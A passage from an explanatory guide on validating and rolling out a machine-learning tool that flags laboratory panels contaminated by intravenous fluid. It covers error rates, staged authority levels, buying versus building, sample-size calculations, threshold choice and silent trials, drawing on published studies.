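The best evidence that contaminated results affect treatment comes from blood counts. Maucione and colleagues studied transfusions at two institutions and judged 6% to 9% of those they could assess to be potentially unnecessary, because diluted blood had made the patient look anaemic. Chart reviewers agreed with 96% of the cases they checked. When a contaminated count had a metabolic panel from the same draw, the panel also looked contaminated in 82% of 4,143 pairs. The example laboratory should therefore check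 every tube from the same draw when the tool flags a panel. Spies co-authored both the metabolic panel study and the transfusion study, so the two are less independent than they may appear.

Nobody knows exactly how common contamination is. Laboratories' own reports to an international working group averaged 0.01% of samples, while some experts put it at around 1%. Shean and colleagues describe a model that, over one year, judged 1.5% of panels to be more than 10% fluid, while staff using the ordinary procedure identified 0.1%. Expert reviewers disagreed with many of the model's flags, so the higher figure may be too high. The example laboratory's 0.5% lies between them, and its tool would behave very differently at other rates:

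| Share of panels contaminated | Missed per day | False holds per day | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.05 | about 10 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | about 10 | 31% |
| 1.5% | 1.5 | about 10 | 58% |

The number of false holds hardly changes, but at the lowest contamination rate staff would investigate about 23 flags to find one contaminated panel. A laboratory should estimate its own rate before it commits to a tool.

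Sensitivity also depends on how severe the contamination is. In Spies and Farnsworth's study, the specimens that technologists caught were typically about one-fifth fluid, and an early model from Spies's group flagged only 3% of simulated panels with 10% saline. A reported sensitivity of 90% therefore means little unless the amount of fluid is stated. The group's later model had a sensitivity of 85.8% and a specificity of 99.3% on internal data, and 100% and 98.0% on external data, according to *Prospective and External Validation of an Ensemble Learning Approach* (2025). In the example laboratory, those specificities would result in about 7 and 20 false holds a day, respectively.

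A false hold usually takes a few minutes of a technologist's time, but the delay is longer if the technologist asks for new blood. *Haematology specimen acceptability*, a survey of Chinese laboratories, found a median delay of 57 minutes for outpatients and 43 minutes for emergency patients after a laboratory rejected a specimen. Most of those specimens had clotted, so the figures are only a rough guide. The worst case is that staff dismiss a true critical result, such as a very high glucose in diabetic ketoacidosis, as contamination. Many false holds also make staff less careful with the correct ones, a danger that *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* raises about mislabelled tubes.

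A false release is much harder to notice than a false hold, which a technologist or ward staff waiting for the result will notice quickly. All 9,767 blood counts that Maucione and colleagues' models classified as contaminated had gone into the patients' records as ordinary results, with no comment. The laboratory therefore can't count on clinicians to catch errors the tool misses, and should run a retrospective check the next day.

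A good procedure for responding to a flag limits the harm from both errors. At Spies and Farnsworth's hospital, the technologist phoned the clinician, and the laboratory suppressed the results only if the clinician agreed that contamination was the most likely explanation. Under one laboratory's written procedure, *Automated Chemistry Contaminated Specimen Alert*, staff ask for a read-back of any critical result, record the nurse's identity, attach a standard comment and reorder the tests urgently. The example laboratory should also require the technologist to phone critical results at once, even when they are flagged, and to say that the specimen may be contaminated.

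### How much authority to give the tool

The same model can do little or a great deal, depending on what the laboratory lets its output trigger. A rollout plan can use five levels of authority, which are a planning device and not a published standard:

- **Checking after release.** The tool reads reports that have already gone out, and a supervisor reviews its flags. Errors waste time, but correct flags arrive late.
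- **Advising before release.** A technologist sees the warning and can release the result anyway.
- **Holding for review.** A flagged result stays in the laboratory until a person clears it. The tool can delay a report but cannot release one.
- **Releasing in agreement with a person.** A result goes out when one technologist and the tool both judge it sound. A second person settles disagreements. The technologist should record a judgement before seeing the tool's, or the agreement means little.
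- **Releasing alone for a defined subset.** The tool clears certain results that would otherwise have waited for a person. This is autoverification by a learned model.

The risk changes most when the tool goes from holding results to releasing them. As long as it can only warn or hold, and the old rules stay on, a contaminated panel that it misses is no more likely to be released than before, unless staff have become less careful. Once the tool can release results, it can send out a panel that the laboratory would otherwise have stopped.

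With autoverification, the tool's advice can affect only the panels that a technologist still reviews. If rules release most panels without review, nobody will read a warning on those panels, so the tool has to hold the results to make any difference.

A tool's authority can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. The University of Texas Medical Branch uses an Ibex prostate cancer tool as a "second look", and its pathologists review every slide and can overrule the tool. One of them told Albert that when she decides in the morning which slides need extra stains, she looks only at those the tool rates as medium or high likelihood. This may be safe, since she examines the rest later, but the tool's ratings now determine which slides she sees first. The plan should describe the tool's authority in terms of what staff will actually do with its output.

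### A stage table for the example laboratory

The numbers in this table are illustrative. It assumes that the day shift handles 400 of the 1,000 panels and that the old rules stay on except as noted in the last row. The director decides on each move to the next stage together with the others named in the last column. A senior technologist on duty can stop the tool at any stage without asking anyone.

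| Stage and authority | Duration | Advance criterion | Stop criterion | Director decides with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local validation; no effect on reports | 6 weeks | Flags 85% of panels with at least 10% fluid; leaves 98.5% of sound panels alone | Misses severe contamination that the old rules catch | Technical supervisor |
| Silent run on all panels | 8 weeks | At most 20 flags a day on average; at least 20% of checkable flags correct; output on time for 99% of panels | Slows the laboratory information system, or the version changes without notice | Planning group |
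| Pilot: advice on day-shift panels that a technologist already reviews | 4 weeks | Staff record a decision on 95% of warnings | A warning delays a critical call | Day-shift lead |
| Pilot: holding on the day shift | 8 weeks | At most 8 holds a day on average; staff clear 90% within 20 minutes; at least 20% of checkable holds correct | A panel that the old rules would have held goes out; a hold delays a critical call | Day-shift lead and a ward representative |
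| Wider use: holding on evenings, then nights | 6 weeks per shift | Same rates, measured separately for each shift | As above, or under 15% of checkable flags correct over two weeks | Lead of each shift |
| Release in agreement with a person, for normal outpatient panels held only by a delta check | Until staff have checked 3,000 | No contaminated panel among those the tool would release | One contaminated panel released | Hospital quality committee |
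| Release alone for the same subset | Review every 3 months | None; any larger subset needs a new plan | One contaminated panel found in a weekly sample check | Hospital quality committee |

The limit of 20 flags a day is based on staffing. If each flag takes six minutes, 20 flags take two hours of a technologist's day, and the expected 14 or 15 take about an hour and a half. A laboratory should find out during the silent run whether it can spare that time.

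During holding, the release of any panel that the old rules would have held is a suitable stop criterion. This should never happen while those rules are on, so a single case means that something is wrong with the installation. "Any false release" would be too strict, because the laboratory expects one every two days and would have to stop the tool in its first week.

Stop criteria also need enough data. If the example tool raises 14 flags a day, one or none will be correct on about one day in 25 by chance alone, so a daily rule would suspend a tool that is working properly roughly once a month. Two weeks of full use produce about 200 flags, enough that a fall from 31% correct to under 15% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The validation and release stages need their own sample-size calculations.

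Night shifts come last because fewer people are there to deal with a hold. Gichoya says in Albert's article that evaluations rarely consider how a tired person works with a model at three in the morning.

### Who should help write the plan

*Activity 2*, a classroom exercise about introducing this same kind of contamination tool, divides the planning among five groups: the laboratory, IT, data science, compliance and front-line clinicians. Each group has "deal breakers" that would end the project. Examples are a maintenance burden that IT cannot sustain, decisions by the tool that compliance cannot audit, and more work for clinicians. A real planning group could have each member write down, before any results come in, what would make them say no.

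ADLM's list is longer and includes ethicists, administrators and patients. A laboratory planning a contamination flag can probably consult most of these people without adding them all to the planning team. But the team should include bench technologists and the nurses or phlebotomists who draw the blood, two groups that the exercise does not list separately. One person should be responsible for the plan, since ADLM warns that responsibility for AI tools is often spread across departments and vendors.

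Bench staff know things that developers can't see in the data. In Spies and Farnsworth's study, a specimen counted as recognised contamination only if it carried the laboratory's standard comment. If technologists in another laboratory sometimes cancel a panel and ask for a new specimen without entering a comment, only they can tell the developer that the records are incomplete. They also know which wards answer the phone and how many screens they already have open. Gichoya says nobody wants to log in to one more system, even for a perfect model.

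Nurses can explain why specimens are contaminated. ADLM's article describes a joint project with nursing in which contributing causes included pausing the pump instead of clamping the line, and leaving some catheter channels unclamped. A model would have kept flagging those specimens without showing staff how to prevent the contamination.

Staff may also conclude that the laboratory doesn't need the tool. Four pathologists at Spectrum Healthcare Partners, a practice in Maine and New Hampshire, independently tried AI algorithms and found them interesting but unlikely to save much time, partly because someone would still have to copy the results into the laboratory information system by hand. The practice put off the purchase. These are individual accounts, and nobody appears to have measured whether involving staff early leads to better rollouts, but asking them takes little effort. The example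 laboratory could give technologists 20 old panels with mock warnings and watch what they do.

### Buying or building

A laboratory that buys a tool can start sooner and with fewer specialists, but it can usually see less of what the tool is doing. This matters in a staged rollout because every criterion in the stage table depends on data from the tool.

| | Bought tool | Tool built in-house |
|---|---|---|
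| Access | Often limited information on training data and known weaknesses | Full access to data, code and thresholds |
| Logs | Whatever the seller records and agrees to export | Whatever the laboratory decides to record, if it builds the logging |
| Control | Seller may decide when to update; thresholds may be fixed | Laboratory decides on updates, thresholds and shutdown |
| Main weakness | Seller changes the product or closes | The few people who understand the tool leave |

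Spies told Albert that nearly every laboratory will find it easier to start with ready-made tools. But he expects many clinical pathology laboratories to have to build their own, because their workflows differ too much for one product to suit them all. His own laboratory has built tools for detecting drip fluid contamination and wrong blood in tube that are in clinical use, but few laboratories have comparable staff. He suggests that laboratories starting out first find out where their data are and who can access them, then set up a database for analysis, which will be useful even if they never run a model.

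Published models offer a middle option. The data and models behind *Practical Machine Learning in the Clinical Laboratory* are free to download, so a laboratory with one capable analyst could adapt them. It would still have to validate the result as its own tool and maintain it for as long as it was in use.

For most laboratories, buying will be more realistic than building, so the contract has to secure the records and control that building would have given them. The example laboratory should insist on an exportable record of every panel the tool examines, including those it does not flag, with the specimen number, time, score, threshold and software version. Without the unflagged panels, nobody can look for false releases. The contract should also require notice before any update, allow the laboratory to refuse or delay it, and let laboratory staff switch the tool off without calling the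 seller. It should cover what happens to the records if the seller fails. While Northwestern Medicine in Chicago was choosing slide-viewing software, one potential supplier went out of business.

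## Testing the tool on the laboratory's own specimens

A company's performance figures come from other laboratories' patients and analysers, so a laboratory has to test the tool on its own specimens. CLIA requires performance evidence before the first patient result, but the more practical reason for local validation is that the tool can fail at this stage without affecting anyone. Spies told Albert that laboratories should validate an AI tool at least as rigorously as an ordinary laboratory test, but that the usual validation may still not be enough, especially for unusual cases, bias and changes in the patient population.

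### Turning the intended use into a test

The example laboratory's tool warns a technologist when a basic metabolic panel may contain at least 10% intravenous fluid. Before anyone looks at the tool's results, the laboratory has to define this task precisely enough to mark each answer right or wrong, because a laboratory that does so afterward can make almost any tool pass. It has to decide whether a flag on a panel with 8% fluid counts as a mistake. Read literally, the definition makes it one, though few technologists would mind the warning. The laboratory also has to decide whether the tool must work for dextrose as well as saline, and for patients with no earlier panel.

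The plan should also record the tool's version and the pass marks, here a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98.5%. If the seller installs a new version during the test, the laboratory has to start again.

### Choosing the specimens

The University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB) tested its prostate cancer tool on archived slides before using it on patients. Harshwardhan Thaker, who leads the pathology department, told Albert that his team picked 318 slides, 104 with cancer and 214 benign. The slides included high-grade and low-grade cancers, samples with very little tumour, unusual forms of cancer, and benign tissue that resembles cancer. Thaker reviewed every slide himself to confirm the original diagnosis before the team ran the tool. It rated 91% of the cancers as high probability and the rest as medium. It also rated two benign slides as high.

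Thaker gives the sensitivity as 100% and the specificity as 99%, but the two figures use different cut-offs. The first counts a medium or high rating as a warning, and the second counts only a high one:

| Ratings that count as a warning | Cancers caught | Benign slides left alone |
|---|---|---|
| High only | 91% | 99% |
| Medium or high | 100% | Not given |

One UTMB pathologist starts her day with the slides rated medium or high, so the second row describes how she works. That row is missing the specificity, which would show how many benign slides she looks at unnecessarily. If the tool had rated 20 benign slides as medium, for example, the specificity would be 90%. A laboratory should choose one cut-off and report both sensitivity and specificity for it.

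A hand-picked set like UTMB's is good for measuring sensitivity because it contains plenty of positives, including difficult ones. It can't show how many wrong flags staff will see on an ordinary day, since a third of the slides had cancer and the team had added benign lookalikes. To estimate that, the laboratory needs a second set of every specimen from an unbroken recent period. The example laboratory could use two weeks of stored panels, 14,000 in all, and expect about 200 flags for staff to review.

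The specimens should be recent because instruments and reagents change. Spies, Rangel and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Methods in Clinical Flow Cytometry*, suggest testing on the newest 20% of the data where such changes are likely, since a random sample could overestimate future performance. They also warn that data used to tune a model's settings cannot then be used to reliably measure its performance. The same applies to thresholds, so a laboratory that chooses its own needs one batch of specimens for choosing it and a batch not yet used for the final test. ADLM recommends including information on test methods with the data. If the example laboratory records the analyser and reagent lot for each panel, it can later check whether the tool's mistakes cluster on one analyser.

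### How many specimens are enough

UTMB's tool missed none of 104 cancers, but its true miss rate may not be zero. If a tool misses a share p of all cancers, the chance that it misses none in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives a handy approximation, the rule of three:

highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 104 cancers this is 2.9%. A tool that misses about 3 cancers in every 100 could therefore have passed UTMB's test without a miss. To exclude a miss rate above 1%, a laboratory needs about 300 positive specimens with no misses, or about 475 with one. The rule also assumes that the specimens are independent. Slides from the same patient tend to look alike, so 104 slides from 50 patients would give a laboratory less information than 104 slides from 104 patients.

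The rule of three is also why the example laboratory's first release stage has 3,000 panels. If staff find no contamination among 3,000 panels that the tool would have released, they can rule out a contamination rate above about 1 in 1,000.

Most tools miss something, and then the laboratory needs a different formula. Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol (2026), in *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning*, used the standard one:

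n = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E²

Here n is the number of faulty specimens, p is the expected sensitivity, E is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To measure a sensitivity of 95% to within one percentage point, they needed about 1,825 faulty results. The example laboratory expects 90% and can accept a margin of four percentage points, so it needs about 216 contaminated panels. Collecting that many would take roughly six weeks if staff could find them all.

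A small test set can lead a laboratory to reject a good tool or accept a poor one. With only 50 contaminated panels, a tool with a true sensitivity of 90% would miss the 85% pass mark about one time in eight, and a tool with a true sensitivity of 80% would pass about one time in five. With 200 panels, those chances fall to about 1% and 4%. Sound panels are so plentiful that there are seldom too few to measure specificity.

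### Settling the truth without the tool

Reviewers should decide whether a specimen was faulty without seeing the tool's output, because if they know the tool flagged it, they may look harder for a reason to agree. An independent laboratory test is even better than a blinded review.

*A Machine Learning Model for the Routine Detection* (2023), by Farrell and colleagues, shows how this can work for blood samples labelled with the wrong patient's name. The researchers applied their model to 38,187 blood counts that had already passed a public hospital's routine checks. Each week for 22 weeks, they took the five samples that the model ranked as most suspicious and tested their blood group and red cell phenotype, a set of other inherited markers. Of the 110 samples tested, 12 came from the wrong patient, a positive predictive value of 10.9%. Blood group doesn't depend on the counts the model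 used, so this is strong evidence that the errors were real. But the team tested only the most suspicious samples, so they couldn't tell how many errors the model missed.

Brendan Graham and Stephen Master of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia checked their model without testing individual samples. Their hospital had introduced a system in which staff scan barcodes on both the patient and the tube, and earlier research had found that such systems reduce mislabelling. In *A multianalyte machine learning model to detect wrong blood*, Graham and Master (2025) report that the model detected errors at about the expected rate in data from before the change, and far fewer afterwards. This supports the model as a whole, but it can't show whether any particular flag was right.

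Contamination by drip fluid has no equivalent of the blood group test, so developers often make their own examples. The model in *Practical Machine Learning in the Clinical Laboratory* started with about 2.5 million basic metabolic panels from one institution. The developers picked some at random and calculated what each would have looked like with saline mixed in, at various proportions. For example, 10% saline would change a typical panel as follows:

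| | Patient's value | With 10% saline |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium (mmol/L) | 140 | 141.4 |
| Potassium (mmol/L) | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Chloride (mmol/L) | 104 | 109 |
| Calcium (mg/dL) | 9.5 | 8.6 |

The model then learned to tell the altered panels from the untouched ones. Simulation gives the developers as many examples as they want, each with a known amount of fluid. But some of the "untouched" panels contained real drip fluid that nobody had noticed, so the model learned to treat those as normal. The simulated panels also follow the mixing formula exactly, while a real specimen may contain two fluids or come from a patient whose condition has changed since the last test.

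Validating such a tool only on simulated panels mostly tests whether it recognises the formula it was trained on. The example laboratory should add real contaminated panels from its records, including some that staff missed at the time and identified later from a clean specimen. It can also mix saline and dextrose into leftover plasma at 5%, 10% and 20% and run the mixtures on its own analysers.

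*Prospective and External Validation of an Ensemble Learning Approach* combined several of these methods. The researchers trained their models on real and simulated contamination, then judged them against computer simulations, mixing experiments and expert review. Sensitivity and specificity were 85.8% and 99.3% on internal data, and 100% and 98.0% on external data. The study also reports the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a single score that reaches 1 for perfect results and falls when many flags are wrong. The MCC was 0.747 on the internal data but only 0.387 on the external data, even though the tool missed no contamination there.

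The reason becomes clearer from the positive predictive value (PPV), which follows from this relation:

MCC² = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (PPV + NPV − 1)

The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged panels that are sound, and here it is close to 1. If all the published figures describe the same panels, about 66% of the flags were correct in the internal data and about 15% in the external data. Part of this gap arises because contamination was, judging by the same figures, about four times as common in the internal set. At the example laboratory's contamination rate of 0.5%, 38% of flags would be correct based on the internal results and 20% based on the external results. The rule of three also applies to the external sensitivity of 100%, so a buyer should ask how many contaminated panels it came from.

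### Setting the threshold when errors are rare

About 4.5 of the example laboratory's 14.5 daily flags, or 31%, are correct. Writing the formula for positive predictive value in odds separates what depends on the tool from what depends on the laboratory:

odds that a flag is correct = odds of contamination × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

The odds of contamination are 5 to 995. Multiplying them by the tool's likelihood ratio, 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90, gives odds of 450 to 995 that a flag is correct, which is again a probability of 31%. The likelihood ratio changes with the threshold. For half of its flags to be correct, the laboratory would need a ratio of 199, which at the same sensitivity means a specificity of about 99.55%.

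Mislabelled tubes are much rarer than contaminated ones. Graham and Master put the rate at about 1 in 3,500 samples, and their clinical colleagues told them that about 20% of alerts would have to be correct. Even if the model caught every mislabelled tube, it could raise only about one false alert for every 875 correctly labelled tubes.

To train the model, the researchers created artificial errors by swapping results between patients in the same department whose samples had been taken at about the same time. Half of the training samples had such an error. For a realistic predictive value, they removed errors from the test data until only three remained among about 11,000 samples. Graham (2024), in *A machine learning approach to protect patients from blood tube mix ups*, describes what happened as they raised the threshold:

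| Threshold | Wrong flags | Correct flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 61 | 3 | 5% |
| 0.99 | about 31 | 3 | 9% |
| Higher | about 11 | 3 | 21% |
| Higher still | fewer | 2 | not given |

Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad report a wide range, from 0.01 to 0.67, because the published study covers more thresholds. The test data contained three errors, so the top value may reflect only two correct flags out of three.

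Three errors are also far too few to measure sensitivity. A model that catches only 37% of mislabelled tubes would still catch all three about one time in 20. The researchers could estimate the number of wrong flags quite well from their 11,000 samples, but they would need many more errors to estimate how many the model misses. They used the same three errors to look for the best threshold, so the 21% may be optimistic.

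Predictive values from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the assumed error rate. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* assumes that 0.5% of samples are mislabelled, about 17 times the rate that Graham and Master use. A tool with a likelihood ratio of 875 would have a predictive value of 20% at their rate and 81% at the higher one.

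The cost of a more sensitive threshold is easiest to see in the blood count study by Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol. They used 63,201 blood counts from a hospital in southern Thailand to train and test models that decide whether a result can go out without review. The best was XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They tested it at two thresholds, one for a sensitivity of 95% and one for 97.5%, and compared it with the hospital's existing rules. The published percentages correspond to roughly these numbers among the 12,641 test results:

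| | Faulty results released | Sound results held for review | Share of all results released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's rules | 432 | 4,756 | 35% |
| Model at 95% sensitivity | 194 | 1,619 | 58% |
| Model at 97.5% sensitivity | 97 | 2,712 | 48% |

The stricter setting halves the false releases but adds almost 1,100 false holds, about 11 for each extra faulty result it stops. Both settings produce fewer false releases and fewer false holds than the hospital's rules.

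The trade-off is worse when faults are rare. Suppose the example laboratory lowered its threshold, raising sensitivity from 90% to 95% but reducing specificity from 99% to 98%. It would catch one more contaminated panel every four days and hold about ten more sound panels every day, or 40 for each extra catch. It would also exceed its limit of 20 flags a day. Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on which errors they catch. Forty reviews may be justified to stop a falsely high glucose that could lead to an insulin dose, but may not be justified to correct a slightly low calcium.

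For the same reason, a laboratory should check which kinds of fault a tool misses. In the Thai study, 18,703 of the 19,540 "faulty" results had a white cell differential (the proportion of each type of white cell) that differed too much from a manual count. Only 358 had blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. Manual counts also vary, so the analyser may have been right in some of these cases. A missed blast matters far more than a small difference in the share of lymphocytes, but overall sensitivity counts them equally.

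The model's measured sensitivities were 95.04% and 97.52%, so close to the targets that the researchers may have set the thresholds using the test results. Sensitivity could be lower on new specimens. The example laboratory should set its threshold on one batch of panels and then see whether the same threshold gives a similar result on the second batch.

### Testing the path from instrument to screen

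So far the laboratory has tested only the model, but in daily work the panel's values also have to reach the model, and its warning has to reach a person in time. Graham describes the connections his hospital still had to build in 2024. The middleware, which connects the analysers to other laboratory software, had to signal to the model that a result was ready. The model's alert had to reach the medical record, where a technologist or clinician would see it.

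A simple test is to send panels with known scores through a test copy of the laboratory's systems and compare the scores at the other end. They should match exactly. The example laboratory should include the awkward cases:

- a glucose in mmol/L instead of mg/dL, so that 100 arrives as 5.6
- a result with a symbol in it, such as "<2.0"
- a repeat test on the same tube, which the tool might mistake for the patient's previous panel
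- two tubes that arrive in the wrong order
- a patient whose two records staff have just merged

Staff should then disconnect the tool and look at the technologist's screen. If a panel the tool never examined looks the same as one it cleared, people will assume the unexamined panel is sound. The screen should mark unexamined panels with a separate message, such as "not checked". Finally, someone should run a tube of plasma with added saline through the analyser and confirm that the warning appears beside the right specimen number before the result goes out.

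The laboratory will need to repeat this test whenever a connected system changes. Matthew Hanna, who chairs CAP's AI committee, told Albert that a new laboratory information system or health record can change a model's output drastically because the data arrive in a different format. He thinks such failures are easy to notice, since almost every case goes wrong. A fault that affects only one test, or only panels from one analyser, could go unnoticed for much longer.

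### Trying to make the tool fail

Researchers often exclude incomplete records from their studies, but laboratories receive them every day. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* began with 799,721 samples and kept 523,844 after removing incomplete blood counts, samples taken within 90 days after a transfusion, and patients with only one sample, so its results don't cover about a third of the original samples. Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol also excluded incomplete records, and they left out delta checks because their models handled missing data poorly.

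The example laboratory should count how many of its panels the tool can score. If the tool can score 70% of them and catches 90% of the contamination in those, it catches only 63% overall, assuming that contamination is equally common in the rest. Staff can also delete values from panels with known contamination to check that the tool either gives a sensible answer or refuses to give one, rather than reading a blank potassium as zero.

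Changes in the measurements need a similar test. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad recommend stress testing, in which a laboratory adds realistic bias, imprecision or changes of method to the data and measures the tool's performance again. They describe a study by Yesil and colleagues, who added 26 combinations of plausible bias to the laboratory values used by a sepsis prediction model. The model's performance varied, but the differences in its main measure were not statistically significant. A contamination tool may be more sensitive to bias in a single test, because a small calibration error could raise chloride, as saline does. The example laboratory could add 2 mmol/L to every chloride result in its two-week set and count the flags. If flags rise from 14 a day to 30, technologists will need to recheck the tool after any change to the chloride method.

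The hardest specimens are uncontaminated ones whose results resemble contamination. Diabetic ketoacidosis raises glucose, and so does dextrose in the tube. A patient who has received several litres of saline may truly have a high chloride. *Prospective and External Validation of an Ensemble Learning Approach* examined this problem with SHAP values, which show how much each input contributed to a model's score. The resulting explanations were plausible for high glucose from either cause. The study also compared how often the tool flagged patients in different demographic and clinical groups, which any laboratory can do with its own data.

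Small groups are a problem because the rule of three applies to each of them separately. If the example laboratory finds 20 panels from patients with ketoacidosis and the tool flags none, the true rate of false holds in that group could still be about 14%. Newborns are harder still because, as Graham notes, blood values can fluctuate a lot in babies a few days old, so a large change from the previous result may be normal. A laboratory with only a few newborn panels can't learn much about how the tool handles them, so the director can leave newborns out of the first procedure until the laboratory has more panels.

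## Running the tool on live work without showing its output

In a silent run, the tool scores live results while the people who release them work as before, without seeing the scores. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists "silent trial", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" among the other names for this. When a laboratory tests a tool on stored panels, every result has already arrived and staff have merged any duplicate records. In live work, the chloride may arrive a minute after the other results, or the patient's previous panel may be filed under an old record number.

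*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review of how hospitals deploy and oversee AI, found silent runs useful as a step between testing on stored data and live use. Researchers carry them out in different ways and have not agreed on a standard, so a laboratory has to write its own protocol.

### Setting up the run

The tool first needs something to start it. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes Stanford's software for running models alongside its medical record system. The software can start a model in two ways. An event trigger sends a case to the model when someone takes an action, such as signing an order, and a timer collects cases at set intervals. The example laboratory needs an event trigger that fires when the last result of a panel is ready, because an hourly timer would score many panels after the laboratory had released them.

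Stanford's system saves each prediction with the patient's identifier, the time and the input values. Later, a second program looks up the outcome and attaches it. When a score is wrong, the saved inputs let staff see whether the model received an incorrect potassium value or scored a correct one badly. The example laboratory should also log when each score was ready and when the report went out, because a correct warning that arrives after release counts as a failure.

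The tool's version has to stay locked during a silent run, as in local validation. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review, recommends this and suggests measuring missing data, delays and the number of alerts.

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) recommends keeping the outputs of a silent run out of the medical record. The example laboratory can store them in a separate database, accessible only to one person who neither releases results nor judges whether a panel was contaminated. It should also check the seller's screens, which may show scores by default. According to the guide, if the run is a research study, the ethics board must assess whether the tool is a medical device.

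As in local validation, reviewers judge whether each panel is sound without seeing its score, so they should receive flagged and unflagged panels in one mixed list. The best unflagged panels to include are those that scored just below the threshold, because most panels picked at random look obviously sound and reviewers could guess that the tool hadn't flagged them.

### What Stanford's models lost on live data

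Corbin and colleagues ran 12 models silently from 11 January to 15 February 2023. When a doctor signed an order for a blood test, a model predicted whether the result would fall outside the normal range. These predictions were meant to help reduce unnecessary testing. The researchers compared the models' AUROC on stored and live data. The AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen abnormal result higher than a randomly chosen normal one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

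| Result predicted | Stored data | Live data | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haematocrit | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Haemoglobin | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Platelets | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| White blood cells | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Albumin | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Blood urea nitrogen | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Calcium | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Creatinine | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
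| Potassium | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Sodium | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Magnesium | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

All 12 models did worse on live data, by about 0.05 on average. Chance could explain some of the smaller falls, such as calcium's, but for six models the 95% confidence intervals for stored and live data do not overlap.

Corbin and colleagues suggest that the data may have drifted, which is plausible because the stored orders ended in 2021. They also suspect that some information in the research database was not yet in the live system when the doctor signed the order, and that they had matched the fields of the two databases imperfectly. They did not measure how much each cause contributed, but the models did better when more of their inputs were available, which supports missing data as an explanation.

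A contamination tool uses fewer inputs, most of them from the laboratory's own system, so it may lose less. The previous panel is probably its weak point, because the software has to find it within seconds.

*The silent trial* describes a much larger fall, in a model that predicts whether a baby's swollen kidney is obstructed. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than guessing, because the babies' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted. After the team corrected these problems, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent data. A laboratory that repairs its tool during the run should likewise test the repaired version on new specimens.

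Computing is a small part of the cost. Stanford spent less than $300 on cloud services for the five weeks, but it needed engineers, data scientists, and specialists in the record system and network security.

### A silent trial in lung cancer

*Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports a silent trial in a working pathology service at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The model, EAGLE, examines an ordinary stained slide of lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer, and estimates whether the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, since patients with the mutation need different drugs. Full genetic sequencing takes two to three weeks, so the hospital also runs a rapid test, which takes about two days but uses up tissue from a tiny biopsy. The researchers wanted to know how many rapid tests the model could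 make unnecessary.

The researchers used earlier cases to set two thresholds for the model's score. Cases below the lower threshold would count as negative and cases above the upper one as positive, and only those in between would still need the rapid test. From May to August 2024, programs checked every hour for newly scanned slides from patients awaiting molecular tests and sent them to the model. Doctors did not see the output, and sequencing of the same tissue block later provided the reference result.

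The trial covered 197 samples from primary tumours, because the model had done worse on tumours that had spread. The AUROC was 0.890, close to the 0.896 on earlier primary samples. The projected saving depends on the thresholds:

| Thresholds | Rapid tests avoided, earlier cases | Rapid tests avoided, silent trial | Negative predictive value, silent trial | Positive predictive value, silent trial |
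|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 25% | 18% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Middle | 39% | 37% | 97.0% | 98.4% |
| Least strict | 43% | 43% | 96.3% | 98.4% |

In the silent trial, these savings range from about 35 to 85 tests. A 2026 article from Mount Sinai reports a saving of more than 40% at the most conservative setting, but the trial's figure for that setting is 18%.

The predictive values are for the model and the rapid test combined. At the strictest setting, 82% of the answers still come from the rapid test, so the result is only weak evidence of how the model performs alone. The rapid test alone had a negative predictive value of 95.4% over the previous two and a half years. The combined values are slightly higher, but their confidence intervals extend below 95.4%, so adding the model could still lower the negative predictive value slightly.

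The trial's 197 samples were also too few to show much about smaller groups of patients. The ASCO Post's *Variability of Open Source AI Models in EGFR Mutation Prediction* (2026) reports a separate study in which the better of the open-source models tested had an AUROC of 0.84 in patients of European ancestry but 0.68 in 95 patients of Asian ancestry. A hospital with many Asian patients would need to measure the tool's performance in that group separately before skipping any rapid tests.

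EAGLE's results were ready in a median of 44 minutes. The model took about 68 seconds per slide, and much of the remaining time was probably the wait for the next hourly check. The team is preparing to collect more data at Mount Sinai before seeking regulatory approval.

Published silent runs of laboratory tools are still hard to find. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval* (2026) describes a silent run at a children's hospital, where a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 heart admissions over six months. Each child's discharge showed whether the prediction was right, but a contamination tool has no such automatic check.

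### How long the run should last

The length depends on how quickly faults turn up:

days = contaminated panels needed ÷ (panels per day × prevalence)

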